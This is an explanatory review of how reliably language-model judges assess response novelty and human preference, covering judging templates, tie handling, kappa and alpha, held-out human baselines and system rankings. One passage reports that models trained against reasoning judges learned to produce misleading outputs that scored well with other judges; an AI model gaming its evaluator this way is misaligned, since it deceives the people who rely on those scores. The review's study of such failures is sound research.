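# How Reliably Language Models Judge the Novelty of Responses and Human Preference

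## How a language model is used as a judge

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to write replies to prompts. An LLM judge is an LLM used to score responses or choose between them. The responses usually come from other language models and range from everyday chat answers to short stories and scientific research proposals. The judge is used in place of people, whose verdicts are slow and expensive to collect, so its usefulness depends on how often it gives the verdict people would have given.

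People usually use a language model judge to assess either human preference or novelty. Human preference is which response people choose when asked which they like better or find more useful. Novelty is how new or unusual a response is relative to some comparison set. It is separate from quality, and a response can easily do well on one and poorly on the other.

### One judgement from start to finish

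Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to remember to water the houseplants, and two models answer. Answer A reads: "Set a repeating alarm on your phone for Sunday morning, and keep a full watering can beside the plants so that the job takes a minute." Answer B reads: "stand the pot on a kitchen scale by the kettle, dry soil is lighter, note the number when its thirsty & water when you see it again. small pots only". Answer A is well written, but its advice is ordinary. Few people would have thought of the method in Answer B, though the writing is a little messy.

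A program pastes the request and both answers into a template. The best-known template comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). It tells the judge to be impartial and to pick the assistant that better follows the user's instructions and answers the question. The criteria are helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It also tells the judge not to let the order of the answers, their length or the assistants' names affect the verdict. The judge writes a short explanation and ends with A, B, or C for a tie. The program then searches the output for that letter and records it.

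Judges sometimes fail to return a usable verdict. In the 2023 tests by Zheng and colleagues, two of the three judges broke the format in up to 3.8% of cases. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) gave 11 models the original human annotators' instructions and a fixed list of permitted answers. Some models still refused or rambled, so the researchers replaced each unusable output with a random label, which kept the number of judgements equal across models but added noise. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) found that judges that reason at length before answering returned nothing when the output limit left room only for a score, so a judge could drop out of a panel without anybody noticing.

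One call is rarely enough, because the verdict may depend on which answer comes first. Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison twice, swapping the answers' positions, and declared a winner only if the same answer won both times. They counted anything else as a tie. *Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark for scientific hypotheses, keeps more information. Its judge picks one of five verdicts, from "significantly better" for one side through a tie to "significantly better" for the other. The benchmark converts these to win shares of 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, then averages the two orders. An answer judged slightly better in one order and tied in the other scores 0.625, whereas Zheng and colleagues' rule would record a tie.

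A recorded tie can therefore mean either that the judge found the answers equal or that it contradicted itself. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, a study of research ideas by Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), the judge cannot declare a tie in a single call. It compares two ideas six times, three in each order, and must name one as more novel each time. A tie is a three–three split.

### Pairwise and pointwise judging

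The procedure described so far is pairwise judging, in which the judge compares two responses and gives one verdict. In pointwise judging, the judge receives a single response and gives it a score or a yes/no verdict. Zheng and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 10. The pointwise prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) requires a whole number from 0 to 100 with no explanation. Sternlicht and colleagues had the judge decide whether a research idea was novel enough for a leading AI conference.

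For the houseplant answers, a sensible judge might return something like this (the verdicts and scores are as invented as the answers):

| Question to the judge | Pairwise verdict | Pointwise scores out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Which answer would people prefer? | A | A: 8, B: 5 |
| Which answer is more novel? | B | A: 2, B: 7 |

Pointwise scores can be compared to produce a pairwise result, but the two formats are not fully interchangeable. If two answers both score 7, the scores give no winner, even if a judge that saw both answers together would have found a difference. A pairwise verdict doesn't show how good either answer is, so answer B can beat answer A on novelty even when both are stale.

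One reason to use pointwise scoring is that it takes fewer calls to the model. Ranking *n* responses takes *n* pointwise calls, while comparing every pair takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2. For 25 responses, that is 25 calls versus 300, not counting repeat comparisons with the two responses in the opposite order.

Pairwise verdicts, however, shift less than absolute scores when the judge model changes. Zheng and colleagues suspected this in 2023, and Anand has since measured it. Under pointwise scoring, judges disagreed enough about which systems were better that adding test questions could not make up for relying on a single judge. That disagreement almost vanished with pairwise verdicts, but a system won more often when its answer came first.

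The wording of the criteria matters at least as much as the format. The 2023 template lists creativity as one of six criteria, and the judge combines all six into a one-letter verdict. A judge following it would probably choose the phone alarm, and the verdict would not show that the kitchen scale was more original. Zheng and colleagues acknowledged this problem and suggested judging each dimension separately. Sternlicht and colleagues did so for novelty, with a prompt that defines novelty and tells the judge to ignore feasibility and clarity. A claim that a judge found some output "more creative" is therefore hard to interpret without seeing the prompt.

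### Novel compared with what

A response is only ever novel relative to something, and researchers have used at least three different comparison sets.

Novelty can be judged against other answers to the same prompt. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) samples several answers from a model and sorts them into groups. Two answers go in different groups if a user who had seen one would likely benefit from seeing the other, so a story retold with the same plot and new character names goes in the same group as the original. The number of groups measures variety. A reward model, which is trained on human comparisons to score or choose responses, separately scores the quality of each answer.

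Novelty can also be judged against what a reader expects. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) had professional writers mark expressions in fiction that they found unusual, surprising or otherwise original. The writers also marked whether each expression made sense on its own and in its context, and an expression counted as creative only if it met all three conditions. The researchers then compared these marks with how rare each expression's word sequences were in a huge collection of text. Rarity was a poor substitute for the writers' judgement. In about 91% of judgements on the rarest quarter of expressions, the writers did not find the expression creative. One writer rated "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers" as creative although its word sequences are common. GPT-5 wrote of a blessing spoken "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs", which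 was rare but did not work in its passage.

For research ideas, the comparison set is earlier published work, and an idea that surprises every reader may still have appeared in print ten years ago. The same response can be novel in one of the three senses and not in another. Advice to check whether a houseplant is dry by weighing it on a kitchen scale might well be the only answer of its kind among a hundred chatbot answers about houseplants, and most readers would find it mildly surprising. But growers have long judged dryness by the weight of a pot, so the advice is not new compared with the gardening literature.

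A judge often lacks the full set of responses it needs for comparison. If a prompt includes only two of a hundred answers, the judge must rely on its training to estimate which answers are common. Comparing a response with published work is harder, because a model's training data ends at some date and its knowledge of obscure papers is patchy even before then.

An obvious fix is to give the judge related work to compare each idea against. Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, gave the judge a scoring rubric and a list of related works along with each idea. Sternlicht and colleagues tried adding five abstracts from a literature search, and their examples show how this can go wrong. In one case, the judge had agreed with the human reviewers that a combination of two concepts was novel. It reversed its verdict after reading papers that each covered one of the concepts, dismissing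 the idea as a simple merger of things already known. In another, the judge had correctly recognised an idea as a combination of known parts, then changed its verdict because the five retrieved papers happened not to cover those parts, as if five abstracts were the whole literature.

### The origin of the method in 2023

LLM judging took its present form in 2023. Zheng and colleagues wanted to measure whether people liked a chatbot's answers, which the standard tests of the day did not measure. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, including writing, coding and mathematics. They also introduced Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer.

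"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" compared the verdicts of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, with about 3,000 votes on MT-Bench answers from 58 people, mostly graduate students. On the first question of each conversation, with ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, and two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. The paper's often-quoted result of over 80% agreement excludes ties. The paper also named the biases that researchers have studied since: towards answers in a particular position, towards longer answers and, more tentatively, towards the judge's own writing.

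The judges in these studies were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the first Claude, and their particular weaknesses don't predict those of a model from late 2026. MT-Bench is still in use, however. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 newer judges on it, and the best of them also agreed with the human labels about 85% of the time.

### Where the verdicts go

The most common use is still comparing models. A developer has two systems answer the same questions, then turns the judge's verdicts into a win rate or an average score. AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench all work roughly this way, and Norman and colleagues point to hundreds of documented deployments in industry. Small differences in these results matter a lot. Anand observes that a new method is accepted as an improvement because it scores 7.4 on MT-Bench where the old one scored 7.2.

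Judges also filter machine-generated ideas, since a system can produce far more hypotheses than a laboratory can test. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that compares its hypotheses in a tournament and gives each an Elo rating, as used to rank chess players. Novelty is one of its default criteria, along with plausibility, testability and safety. In *Robin* (2025), a system that proposes drug treatments, one company's model writes the hypotheses and another company's model ranks them, using a prompt derived from experts' comparisons. *CytoCoScientist* (2026) tests only the top four candidates from each round against patient data. If the judge wrongly ranks a good hypothesis fifth, the mistake is hard to detect because nobody tests that hypothesis.

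The last use of a judge is in training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a score for each, and learns to produce answers like those that scored well. A judge can supply the scores when there is no answer key. *DR Tulu* (2025) uses a judge this way to score long research reports, with a list of weighted criteria for each question.

A judge's error does more harm when its scores are used as training rewards than when they are used to compare models. A wrong reward changes the model being trained, and the change can affect its answers to questions the judge never scored. An error in a ranking can be corrected later with a better judge.

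Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", with a judge deciding which answers earned the reward. The judge was strict and rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire or Yugoslavia. On questions absent from its training, the trained model then refused to name 98% of the capitals of this kind that it had known before. It had not forgotten them, since it answered 94% of them correctly once the researchers blocked the words "I don't know". The judge's rejection of a whole category thus spread to new questions, but when a judge rewarded a single wrong answer, the model memorised it for that one question and almost nothing carried over.

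A model in training can also learn to exploit its judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained with judges that reason before answering learned to write misleading outputs. These outputs earned high scores from a stronger judge that had not directly scored the models during training. They also scored well with other LLM judges on Arena-Hard.

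## How agreement with people is scored

Most claims about an LLM judge's reliability rest on raw agreement, the share of items on which the judge's verdict matches the human label. GPT-4's raw agreement on MT-Bench was 85%, but it fell to 66% when Zheng and colleagues included ties, so the percentage means little unless the reader knows how the researchers handled ties. It also depends on how often the verdict and label would match by chance, and on whether the label came from one person or several.

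### What to do with ties

Suppose a person and a judge compare the same 100 pairs of answers, and both may call a tie. They pick the same winner on 52 pairs and opposite winners on 12. Both call a tie on 6 pairs. On the other 30, one of them calls a tie while the other picks a winner. Researchers could report any of four figures for these verdicts:

| Tie rule | Calculation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
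| Leave out every pair with a tie | 52 / 64 | 81% |
| Half credit when only one side calls a tie | (52 + 6 + 15) / 100 | 73% |
| No credit when only one side calls a tie | (52 + 6) / 100 | 58% |
| Count everything except opposite winners as agreement | 88 / 100 | 88% |

Leaving ties out removes many of the hardest pairs. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that ties were concentrated in close contests, with a median tie rate of 21% where people liked two models almost equally. How ties are scored also affects how many judgments a comparison needs. At the tenth percentile of preference margins, detecting which model people preferred took 186 judgments with ties dropped, 300 with each tie split evenly, and 385 with every tie counted against the same model.

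Giving no credit when only the judge or only people call a tie has a different fault, because a judge that rarely calls ties is marked as disagreeing whenever people call one. In *ReFigBench* (2026), a test of how well models rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, the judge gave numerical scores, which were almost never equal, while people often called ties. The judge picked the same side as people in 72.4% of the cases where people picked one. When ties counted as a third category, agreement dropped to 51–53%.

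The scoring rule can determine whether a judge appears to agree with people more often than people agree with each other. For *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two researchers ranked research proposals on five criteria. They agreed exactly in 44% of comparisons, while a person and a judge agreed exactly in about 64%. The researchers' figure was lower because one of them called far more ties than the other. On clarity, they agreed exactly only 20% of the time but never picked opposite winners. Across all the criteria, the two researchers avoided picking opposite winners in 90% of comparisons, and a person and a judge did so in 90% to 93%.

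### Agreement beyond chance

A judge that guesses at random between two answers will agree with a person half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Write *p_o* for the share of items on which the two raters actually agree, and *p_e* for the share on which luck alone would make them agree. Then

κ = (*p_o* − *p_e*) / (1 − *p_e*).

To get *p_e*, imagine that each rater keeps the same mix of labels but hands them out without looking at the items.

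If a judge and a person each prefer answer A half the time, they would both choose A by chance on 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of pairs and both choose B on another 25%, so *p_e* is 0.50. If they actually agree on 80% of pairs, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. If they instead sort research ideas into "novel" and "not novel", and each says "not novel" 90% of the time, *p_e* is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Agreement on 85% of ideas then gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. This is less than a third of the kappa in the first example, although raw agreement is five points higher.

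Out of 200 ideas, the judge and the person each call 20 novel, but they agree on only 5 of those. Nearly all of their agreement comes from the 165 ideas that neither called novel. A judge that called every idea "not novel" would have higher raw agreement with the person, at 90%, but a kappa of zero.

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), two judges matched the majority preference of three experts at similar rates, 75.3% for GPT-5-Thinking and 73.9% for Gemini-2.5-Pro, but their kappas were 0.44 and 0.27. These figures imply chance agreement of about 56% for GPT-5-Thinking and 64% for Gemini-2.5-Pro, so Gemini's verdicts leaned more heavily towards the side that the experts usually favoured.

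A kappa and the raw agreement figure beside it are comparable only if they treat ties the same way. Norman and colleagues report 85% agreement on MT-Bench and a kappa of about 0.48, but their raw figure leaves out the pairs that people called ties. If verdicts were split evenly between two options, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70, so ties probably account for much of the difference between the raw figure and the kappa.

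One weakness of kappa is that it depends on the mix of labels, so a judge with the same error rate on two datasets can get very different kappas if their mixes differ. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) reviews a long dispute over this. One alternative, Gwet's AC1, often stays higher when one label dominates. But it models chance agreement differently, so it can't simply replace kappa in a table.

*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) objects to any chance correction when the right answers are known, and recommends averaging the judge's accuracy on each label instead. If the person's labels in the example above were the right answers, the judge would have found 25% of the novel ideas and correctly rejected 92% of the others, for an average of 58%. The objection is sound when right answers exist, but human preference has none apart from what people choose, so researchers want to measure agreement with people.

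### Scales and correlations

Many judges give scores, and on a five-point scale a small disagreement should count less than a large one. Krippendorff's alpha allows for this and works with any number of raters. It equals 1 − *D_o*/*D_e*, where *D_o* is the average distance between ratings of the same item and *D_e* is the average distance expected if all the ratings were shuffled at random among the items. Like kappa, it is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for agreement below chance.

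Kappa also has a weighted form for scales, which penalizes a one-level miss less than a larger one, whereas exact matching counts both as complete failures. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), one judge's scores had a weighted kappa of 0.84 with the experts' labels and were within one level of them on 98.5% of 135 examples.

Rank correlation measures only whether two raters put items in the same order. Kendall's tau is the share of item pairs that both raters order the same way, minus the share that they order in opposite ways. Spearman's rho is an ordinary correlation computed on ranks instead of scores. Neither changes if the judge marks everything too harshly. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) illustrate how a high correlation can hide this problem with a hypothetical judge that scores every answer 0.3 points too low on a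 scale from 0 to 1. Its ordinary correlation with people is 0.95, but its kappa is 0.45. They also tested 54 real judges on 1,994 answers. Of these, 36 reached a correlation of at least 0.80, but only 27 of the 36 also matched individual people about as closely as people matched each other, or more closely.

Tau also handles ties poorly and is sometimes undefined. *Ties Matter* (2023) therefore recommends a simpler statistic, the share of pairs that an automatic metric either orders correctly or correctly predicts to be tied.

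### Why a judge can agree with people more than they agree with each other

Researchers often compare a judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with one another. If the judge's agreement is higher, they may conclude that it has reached or passed human level. But the way agreement is calculated can make the judge's number higher even when its judgement is no better than a person's.

Suppose that every comparison has two possible answers and that each person independently gives the majority answer with probability *h*. Two people agree when both give the majority answer or both give the other one, which happens with probability *h*² + (1 − *h*)². A judge that always gives the majority answer agrees with a person with probability *h*. If *h* = 0.8, two people agree 0.64 + 0.04 = 68% of the time, while the judge agrees with a person 80% of the time.

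The judge's lead equals (2*h* − 1)(1 − *h*). It is positive whenever most people, but not all, prefer the same answer, and it peaks at 12.5 points when *h* is 0.75. Such a judge predicts the crowd well, but it isn't necessarily better than a person at telling good answers from bad ones, because the one person in five who dissents may just like the other answer rather than be mistaken.

The comparison becomes more lopsided if researchers score the judge against a pooled label, such as a panel's majority vote, but score people against one another. Suppose the judge and each person give the majority view 80% of the time. The judge's 80% agreement with the majority then appears to beat the 68% agreement between people, even though each person would also score 80% against the majority.

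The derivation assumes two options with no ties, people who answer independently, and the same *h* for every person and every item. It also treats the pooled label as the true majority view, though a panel of three will sometimes get that wrong. In practice *h* varies between items, which narrows the gap between how often people side with the majority and how often two people agree. If half the items are unanimous and the other half split 60–40, people still side with the majority 80% of the time, but two people agree on 76% of items. Raters who trained together or discussed the items would agree more often than the formula predicts.

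The way agreement is scored can change a study's conclusion. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues, 2026), 288 people compared arguments for banning single-use plastics. Each person saw 10 of 50 pairs and had to pick the more persuasive argument in each. GPT-5-mini judged all 50 pairs and agreed with the majority on 72% of them. Two people judging the same pair agreed only 56% of the time, and their chance-corrected agreement (alpha) was 0.118.

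On average, 65.2% of the people who judged a pair sided with its majority. The judge's 72% should be compared with this figure, which cuts its lead from 16 points to 7. The simple model fits these data fairly well. With *h* = 0.652, it predicts that two people will agree 55% of the time, close to the 56% that the researchers measured. By the same reasoning, the judge would agree with one randomly chosen participant about 57% of the time (0.72 × 0.652 + 0.28 × 0.348), hardly more often than another participant would. Because there were only 50 pairs, the 72% is uncertain by about 12 points either way.

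Bamberger and colleagues also report that in 84.1% of cases the judge matched the rest of the group at least as well as a left-out participant did. Most of that figure comes from ties, where the judge and the left-out participant choose the same argument. These ties count as successes for the judge. Another participant in the judge's place would score about 78%, which is the 56% of cases where two people choose alike plus half of the remaining 44%.

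### Comparing the judge with a held-out person

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that scoring models against the majority label of three people, instead of against each person separately, raised alpha by 0.08 on average. The benchmark of scientific laws measures how well its judges agree with labels combined from five experts, then compares this pooled score with an unpooled one, the agreement between pairs of experts.

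One fair alternative to pooling annotators' labels is to compare the judge with each annotator separately, and the annotators with one another in pairs. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests chatbots for harmful behaviour towards users, did this with six annotators. Its judge agreed with them 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), and they agreed with one another 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76).

The other alternative is to pool on both sides. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, did this for three existing datasets from software engineering. In each, people had rated short texts or code, and an earlier study had named a best LLM judge:

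- 1,163 summaries of Java and Python code, each with three ratings for content adequacy, conciseness and fluency. The judge was GPT-4-turbo.
- 400 commit messages, the notes programmers attach to changes in their code. Six people rated how well each message described what had changed and why. The judge was GPT-4.
- 124 snippets of Java code, which nine students rated for readability. The judge was Mistral Large.

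For each item, the pooled label was the median rating. He and colleagues measured the judge's agreement with that label, as the earlier studies had done. Then they held out one person at a time and measured that person's agreement with the median of everybody else on the panel. This is the matched human baseline, because both the judge and the person now face a pooled label. The figures are alphas over all items:

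| Dataset and criterion | People with one another | Held-out person with the panel | Judge with the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java summaries, content adequacy | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Java summaries, conciseness | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Java summaries, fluency | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Python summaries, content adequacy | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Python summaries, conciseness | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
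| Python summaries, fluency | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Commit messages, what changed | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Commit messages, why it changed | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Java code, readability | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

The judge scores lower than the held-out person in all nine rows. In two of them, the usual comparison would have put the judge ahead, by 0.75 to 0.69 for why the code changed and by 0.28 to 0.23 for readability. The shortfalls in those two rows are the least certain, and neither is statistically significant. If anything, the method slightly favours the judge, because the median of a full panel is usually a steadier target than the median of a panel with one member missing.

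These averages combine items that people agreed on with items that they didn't, so He and colleagues sorted the items into high, partial and low consensus. For commit messages, high consensus meant that all six people gave the same score, and low meant that their scores spanned at least two points. Half of the messages had low consensus on why the code changed.

Something similar happens with chat replies. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) collected five people's ratings of each reply. A judge using a five-point scale agreed much better with the most common rating when all five people had chosen it (0.63) than when only two had (0.34).

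In the software study, the judges appeared to outperform people only on the disputed items. On low-consensus commit messages, GPT-4's agreement with the pooled label for why the code changed was 0.63, while people's agreement with one another was 0.40. A held-out person's agreement with the pooled label was 0.57, which accounts for most of the difference, and the remaining gap was not significant.

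On low-consensus code summaries, matching the baseline did not make the comparison fair. GPT-4-turbo scored 0.45 for content adequacy in Java and 0.41 in Python, while the held-out people scored about zero. Summaries were put in this group because these same raters disagreed about them. Some are truly contentious, and on others one rater may have made a mistake. Either way, selecting for disagreement guarantees low agreement among the raters, but it doesn't lower the judge's agreement in the same way because the judge's scores weren't used in the selection.

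He and colleagues tested this explanation by treating one of the three human raters as the judge and using the disagreement between the other two to decide which summaries were disputed. The rater acting as judge beat the human baseline by 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python. GPT-4-turbo's lead on the same summaries was smaller, at 0.26 and 0.30. Because an ordinary rater can also get a lead when placed in the judge's position, such a lead is not evidence of superhuman judgement.

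The commit messages had enough raters for a second check, in which three people decided which messages were disputed and the other three supplied the ratings. The researchers repeated this for all 20 ways of choosing the first group. GPT-4's lead on explaining the reason for a change shrank to 0.03. It kept a small, statistically significant lead of 0.07 when the researchers compared it with individual people without any pooling. A judge that stays close to the middle of the panel would have such a lead, as derived above.

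He and colleagues also tried GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are all newer than the original judges, along with two methods that combine several model calls. None of the five beat the original judge in more than four of the nine rows. The best results were on readability, where the two combined methods scored 0.52 and 0.46, at least matching the held-out person's 0.40.

Alpha can also mislead in these subgroups, much as kappa did with the novel ideas. On the 85 messages where all six people gave the same score for the reason behind a change, Claude Opus 4.8 had an alpha of −0.03. He et al. attribute such low values to the skewed distribution of scores in that group.

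Human-Ceiling Agreement, proposed by He and colleagues, is a single score that measures how much closer a judge comes to individual ratings than a random scorer does, as a fraction of the improvement that people achieve. Items on which people agree count for more. Suppose all scores from 1 to 5 are equally common and three people give an item 5, 5 and 5. A random scorer would be 2 points off on average and the people are 0 points apart, so the item's weight is the difference, 2. Ratings of 4, 4 and 3 get a weight of two-thirds. Ratings of 1, 3 and 5 get no weight, because those people are further from one another than a random scorer is from them. A judge that gives 4 to each of the first two items scores 0.60. Some judges score above 1 on readability, which again means only that they are closer to individual people than people are to each other.

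The held-out baseline is the most useful part of this work, and it isn't specific to software. The results may not generalize beyond software, though, because rating a commit message is a narrower task than judging which chat answer is nicer to read, and none of the six criteria is novelty.

### Single verdicts and rankings of systems

Everything so far concerns agreement on single items. Many users of LLM judges care only about which of several systems is best overall, and a judge can get that right even if it misjudges many individual answers.

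Suppose people prefer system X to system Y on 60% of prompts, and the judge agrees with them on 70% of prompts, with random errors. The judge will choose X on 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of prompts. In general, if people prefer X with frequency *w* and the judge's accuracy is *a*, the judge's win rate for X is 0.5 + (2*a* − 1)(*w* − 0.5). Random errors shrink the gap between the systems without reversing it, as long as the judge is right more than half the time. This judge would put X ahead about 79% of the time over 100 prompts and about 99% of the time over 1,000.

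Systematic errors don't cancel in this way. If the judge is also biased toward Y's style and chooses Y on an extra 6% of prompts, X's win rate falls to 48%. Adding more prompts then makes the wrong conclusion, that Y is better, look more certain.

A judge that gives poor verdicts on pairs of texts can still rank the texts fairly well, partly because swapping two nearly equal texts has little effect on how well the ranking agrees with people's. In *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), judges contradicted themselves mostly on texts that people had scored about equally. The small model Gemma-3-4B was consistent on only 19% of pairs with equal human scores and on 53% of pairs that were clearly different, but its ranking of the texts still had a correlation of 0.67 with the human ranking.

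How often this rescue works in practice depends on the judge. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five models re-judge 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, covering nine chat systems. Before running the test, they predicted that agreement on single verdicts would be low and that the rankings would nonetheless match, with a median tau above 0.8. They were right only about the verdicts:

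| Judge | Kappa on single verdicts | Tau for the ranking | System pairs in the wrong order, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 |

The kappas might have been higher under another design. Each human label is a single visitor's vote, so even a judge that always predicted the majority view would often disagree with it. Han and Kim also excluded comparisons that visitors had called ties but still let the judges call ties, so every tie from a judge (12% to 22% of verdicts) counted as a disagreement.

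The results for the two best judges support the averaging argument, since each of their verdicts was less noisy than a single person's vote. People had a statistically clear preference in 23 pairs of systems, and each of these judges picked the right winner in 22. In those 22 pairs, 25 verdicts were enough to identify the winner reliably, while eight of the 23 pairs required 50 or more human votes. GPT-6 Luna reached a clear conclusion on only 14 of the 23 pairs and was wrong on half of those.

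A judge with a kappa of 0.2 or 0.3 may therefore rank systems nearly correctly or rather poorly, and nine systems are too few to show from the ranking alone whether its errors are random. A developer also cannot safely choose a judge for ranking systems by its agreement with people on single items, or the reverse. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) found that the judges that agreed best with people on single items were not always the best at reproducing a human ranking of systems.

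A leaderboard can still be reliable when many verdicts are wrong, because random errors average out over enough prompts. This averaging doesn't help a pipeline that uses a judge to pick which hypothesis to test, because the pipeline acts on individual verdicts.

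## How well judges predict which response people prefer

The best judges of 2026 agree with people on everyday chat answers about as often as GPT-4 did in 2023. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the human label on 85.1% of the MT-Bench pairs that people had not called ties, compared with 85% for GPT-4. Judges do much worse on other tasks, matching about two-thirds of people's votes on long data-science reports and about half of their verdicts on where an advert should go in an answer.

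### 21 judges on three benchmarks

Norman and colleagues based the newer figure on about 541,000 verdicts, which they collected from 21 models in March and April 2026. The models came from nine providers and ranged from small, cheap ones to the strongest releases of that spring. Every judge used the same pairwise template and the setting that makes output most repeatable. Some of the models normally reason before they answer, but the researchers switched this off or cut it to a minimum, so the results may understate what those models can do, especially on problems with a right answer.

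The judges worked through three benchmarks:

- MT-Bench, with 2,391 comparisons of chat answers and labels for which answer people preferred.
- JudgeBench, with 350 pairs of responses on mathematics, coding, writing and analysis. Its labels mark which response is objectively correct.
- RewardBench, with 2,981 pairs in which the benchmark's makers designated one response as the better one.

The table gives raw agreement for eight of the judges, with kappa in brackets.

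| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.1% (0.48) | 92.0% (0.78) | 94.2% (0.87) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% (0.51) | 96.4% (0.84) | 95.6% (0.90) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% (0.49) | 95.6% (0.88) | 94.3% (0.88) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% (0.47) | 66.4% (0.28) | 89.2% (0.77) |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% (0.46) | 81.2% (0.61) | 94.0% (0.88) |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% (0.45) | 66.7% (0.31) | 88.3% (0.75) |
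| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% (0.41) | 64.5% (0.29) | 82.9% (0.62) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78.8% (0.38) | 69.6% (0.37) | 90.1% (0.80) |

On MT-Bench, all 21 judges score between 78.8% and 85.1%, and 14 of them are within about two points of the best. The order of those 14 means little, because sampling error alone is about 1.6 points either way. The same judges range more widely on JudgeBench, from 64.5% to 96.4%. Llama 3.3 70B has the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench and the second-lowest on JudgeBench. Across three successive OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, kappa rises from 0.31 to 0.49 to 0.61 on JudgeBench but barely changes on MT-Bench (0.45, 0.45 and 0.46).

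The contrast arises because JudgeBench labels record which answer is correct, while MT-Bench labels record which answer a person preferred. A judge can work out the correct answer, so a model that is better at mathematics and coding is a better judge on JudgeBench, and its accuracy can approach 100%. People may disagree about which MT-Bench answer they prefer, which limits how often a judge can match the labels.

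Disagreement between voters limits how well any judge can do. Two voters agreed 81% of the time in the 2023 data. By the reasoning about majority views in the previous section, a judge that always sided with the majority would agree with a single voter between 81% and 89% of the time. The low end applies if all the disagreement comes from pairs on which people split evenly, and the high end if every pair is equally contentious. The best judges are already in that range. If the labels are single votes, as in the 2023 study, there is little room left on MT-Bench to show that one strong judge predicts taste better than another.

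A developer who picks a judge by its MT-Bench score is choosing almost at random among the leading models. JudgeBench separates these models clearly, but it measures how well they spot the correct answer, so it is little help in finding a judge that can predict which of two correct answers people will prefer.

### Why kappa is so low on MT-Bench

Norman and colleagues attribute the difference between 85% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.48 to chance agreement, which they put at about one-third on MT-Bench because a label can be A, B or a tie. That is too low to explain the difference, since it would give a kappa of 0.78. A kappa of 0.48 on the same pairs would require chance agreement of about 71%, because (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) = 0.48. An even split between two answers gives chance agreement of only 50%.

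RewardBench is a useful check because its labels contain no ties. When chance agreement is 50%, kappa is lower than raw agreement by exactly the judge's error rate. GPT-5.4 was wrong on 6.0% of RewardBench pairs, and its kappa was 6.2 points below its raw agreement, close to the expected 6.0. On MT-Bench, it was wrong on 16.4% of pairs, but its kappa was 38 points below its raw agreement.

The difference probably comes from ties, which the raw figure leaves out. The researchers don't say explicitly that kappa includes ties, but they suggest it by describing kappa as a comparison with the whole set of human labels and calling the MT-Bench labels three-way.

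A second study gives an idea of how large the effect could be. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, used a sample of 4,000 MT-Bench labels, of which 900 were ties. Take a judge that matches people on 85% of the untied pairs and never calls a tie itself. Over all the pairs, it would have:

- raw agreement of 0.775 × 0.85, or 66%
- chance agreement of 2 × 0.3875 × 0.5, or 39%
- a kappa of (0.66 − 0.39) / (1 − 0.39), or 0.44

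The 66% matches GPT-4's figure with ties included. A judge that correctly identified even a few of the ties would have a slightly higher kappa, in the middle of the range Norman's team measured.

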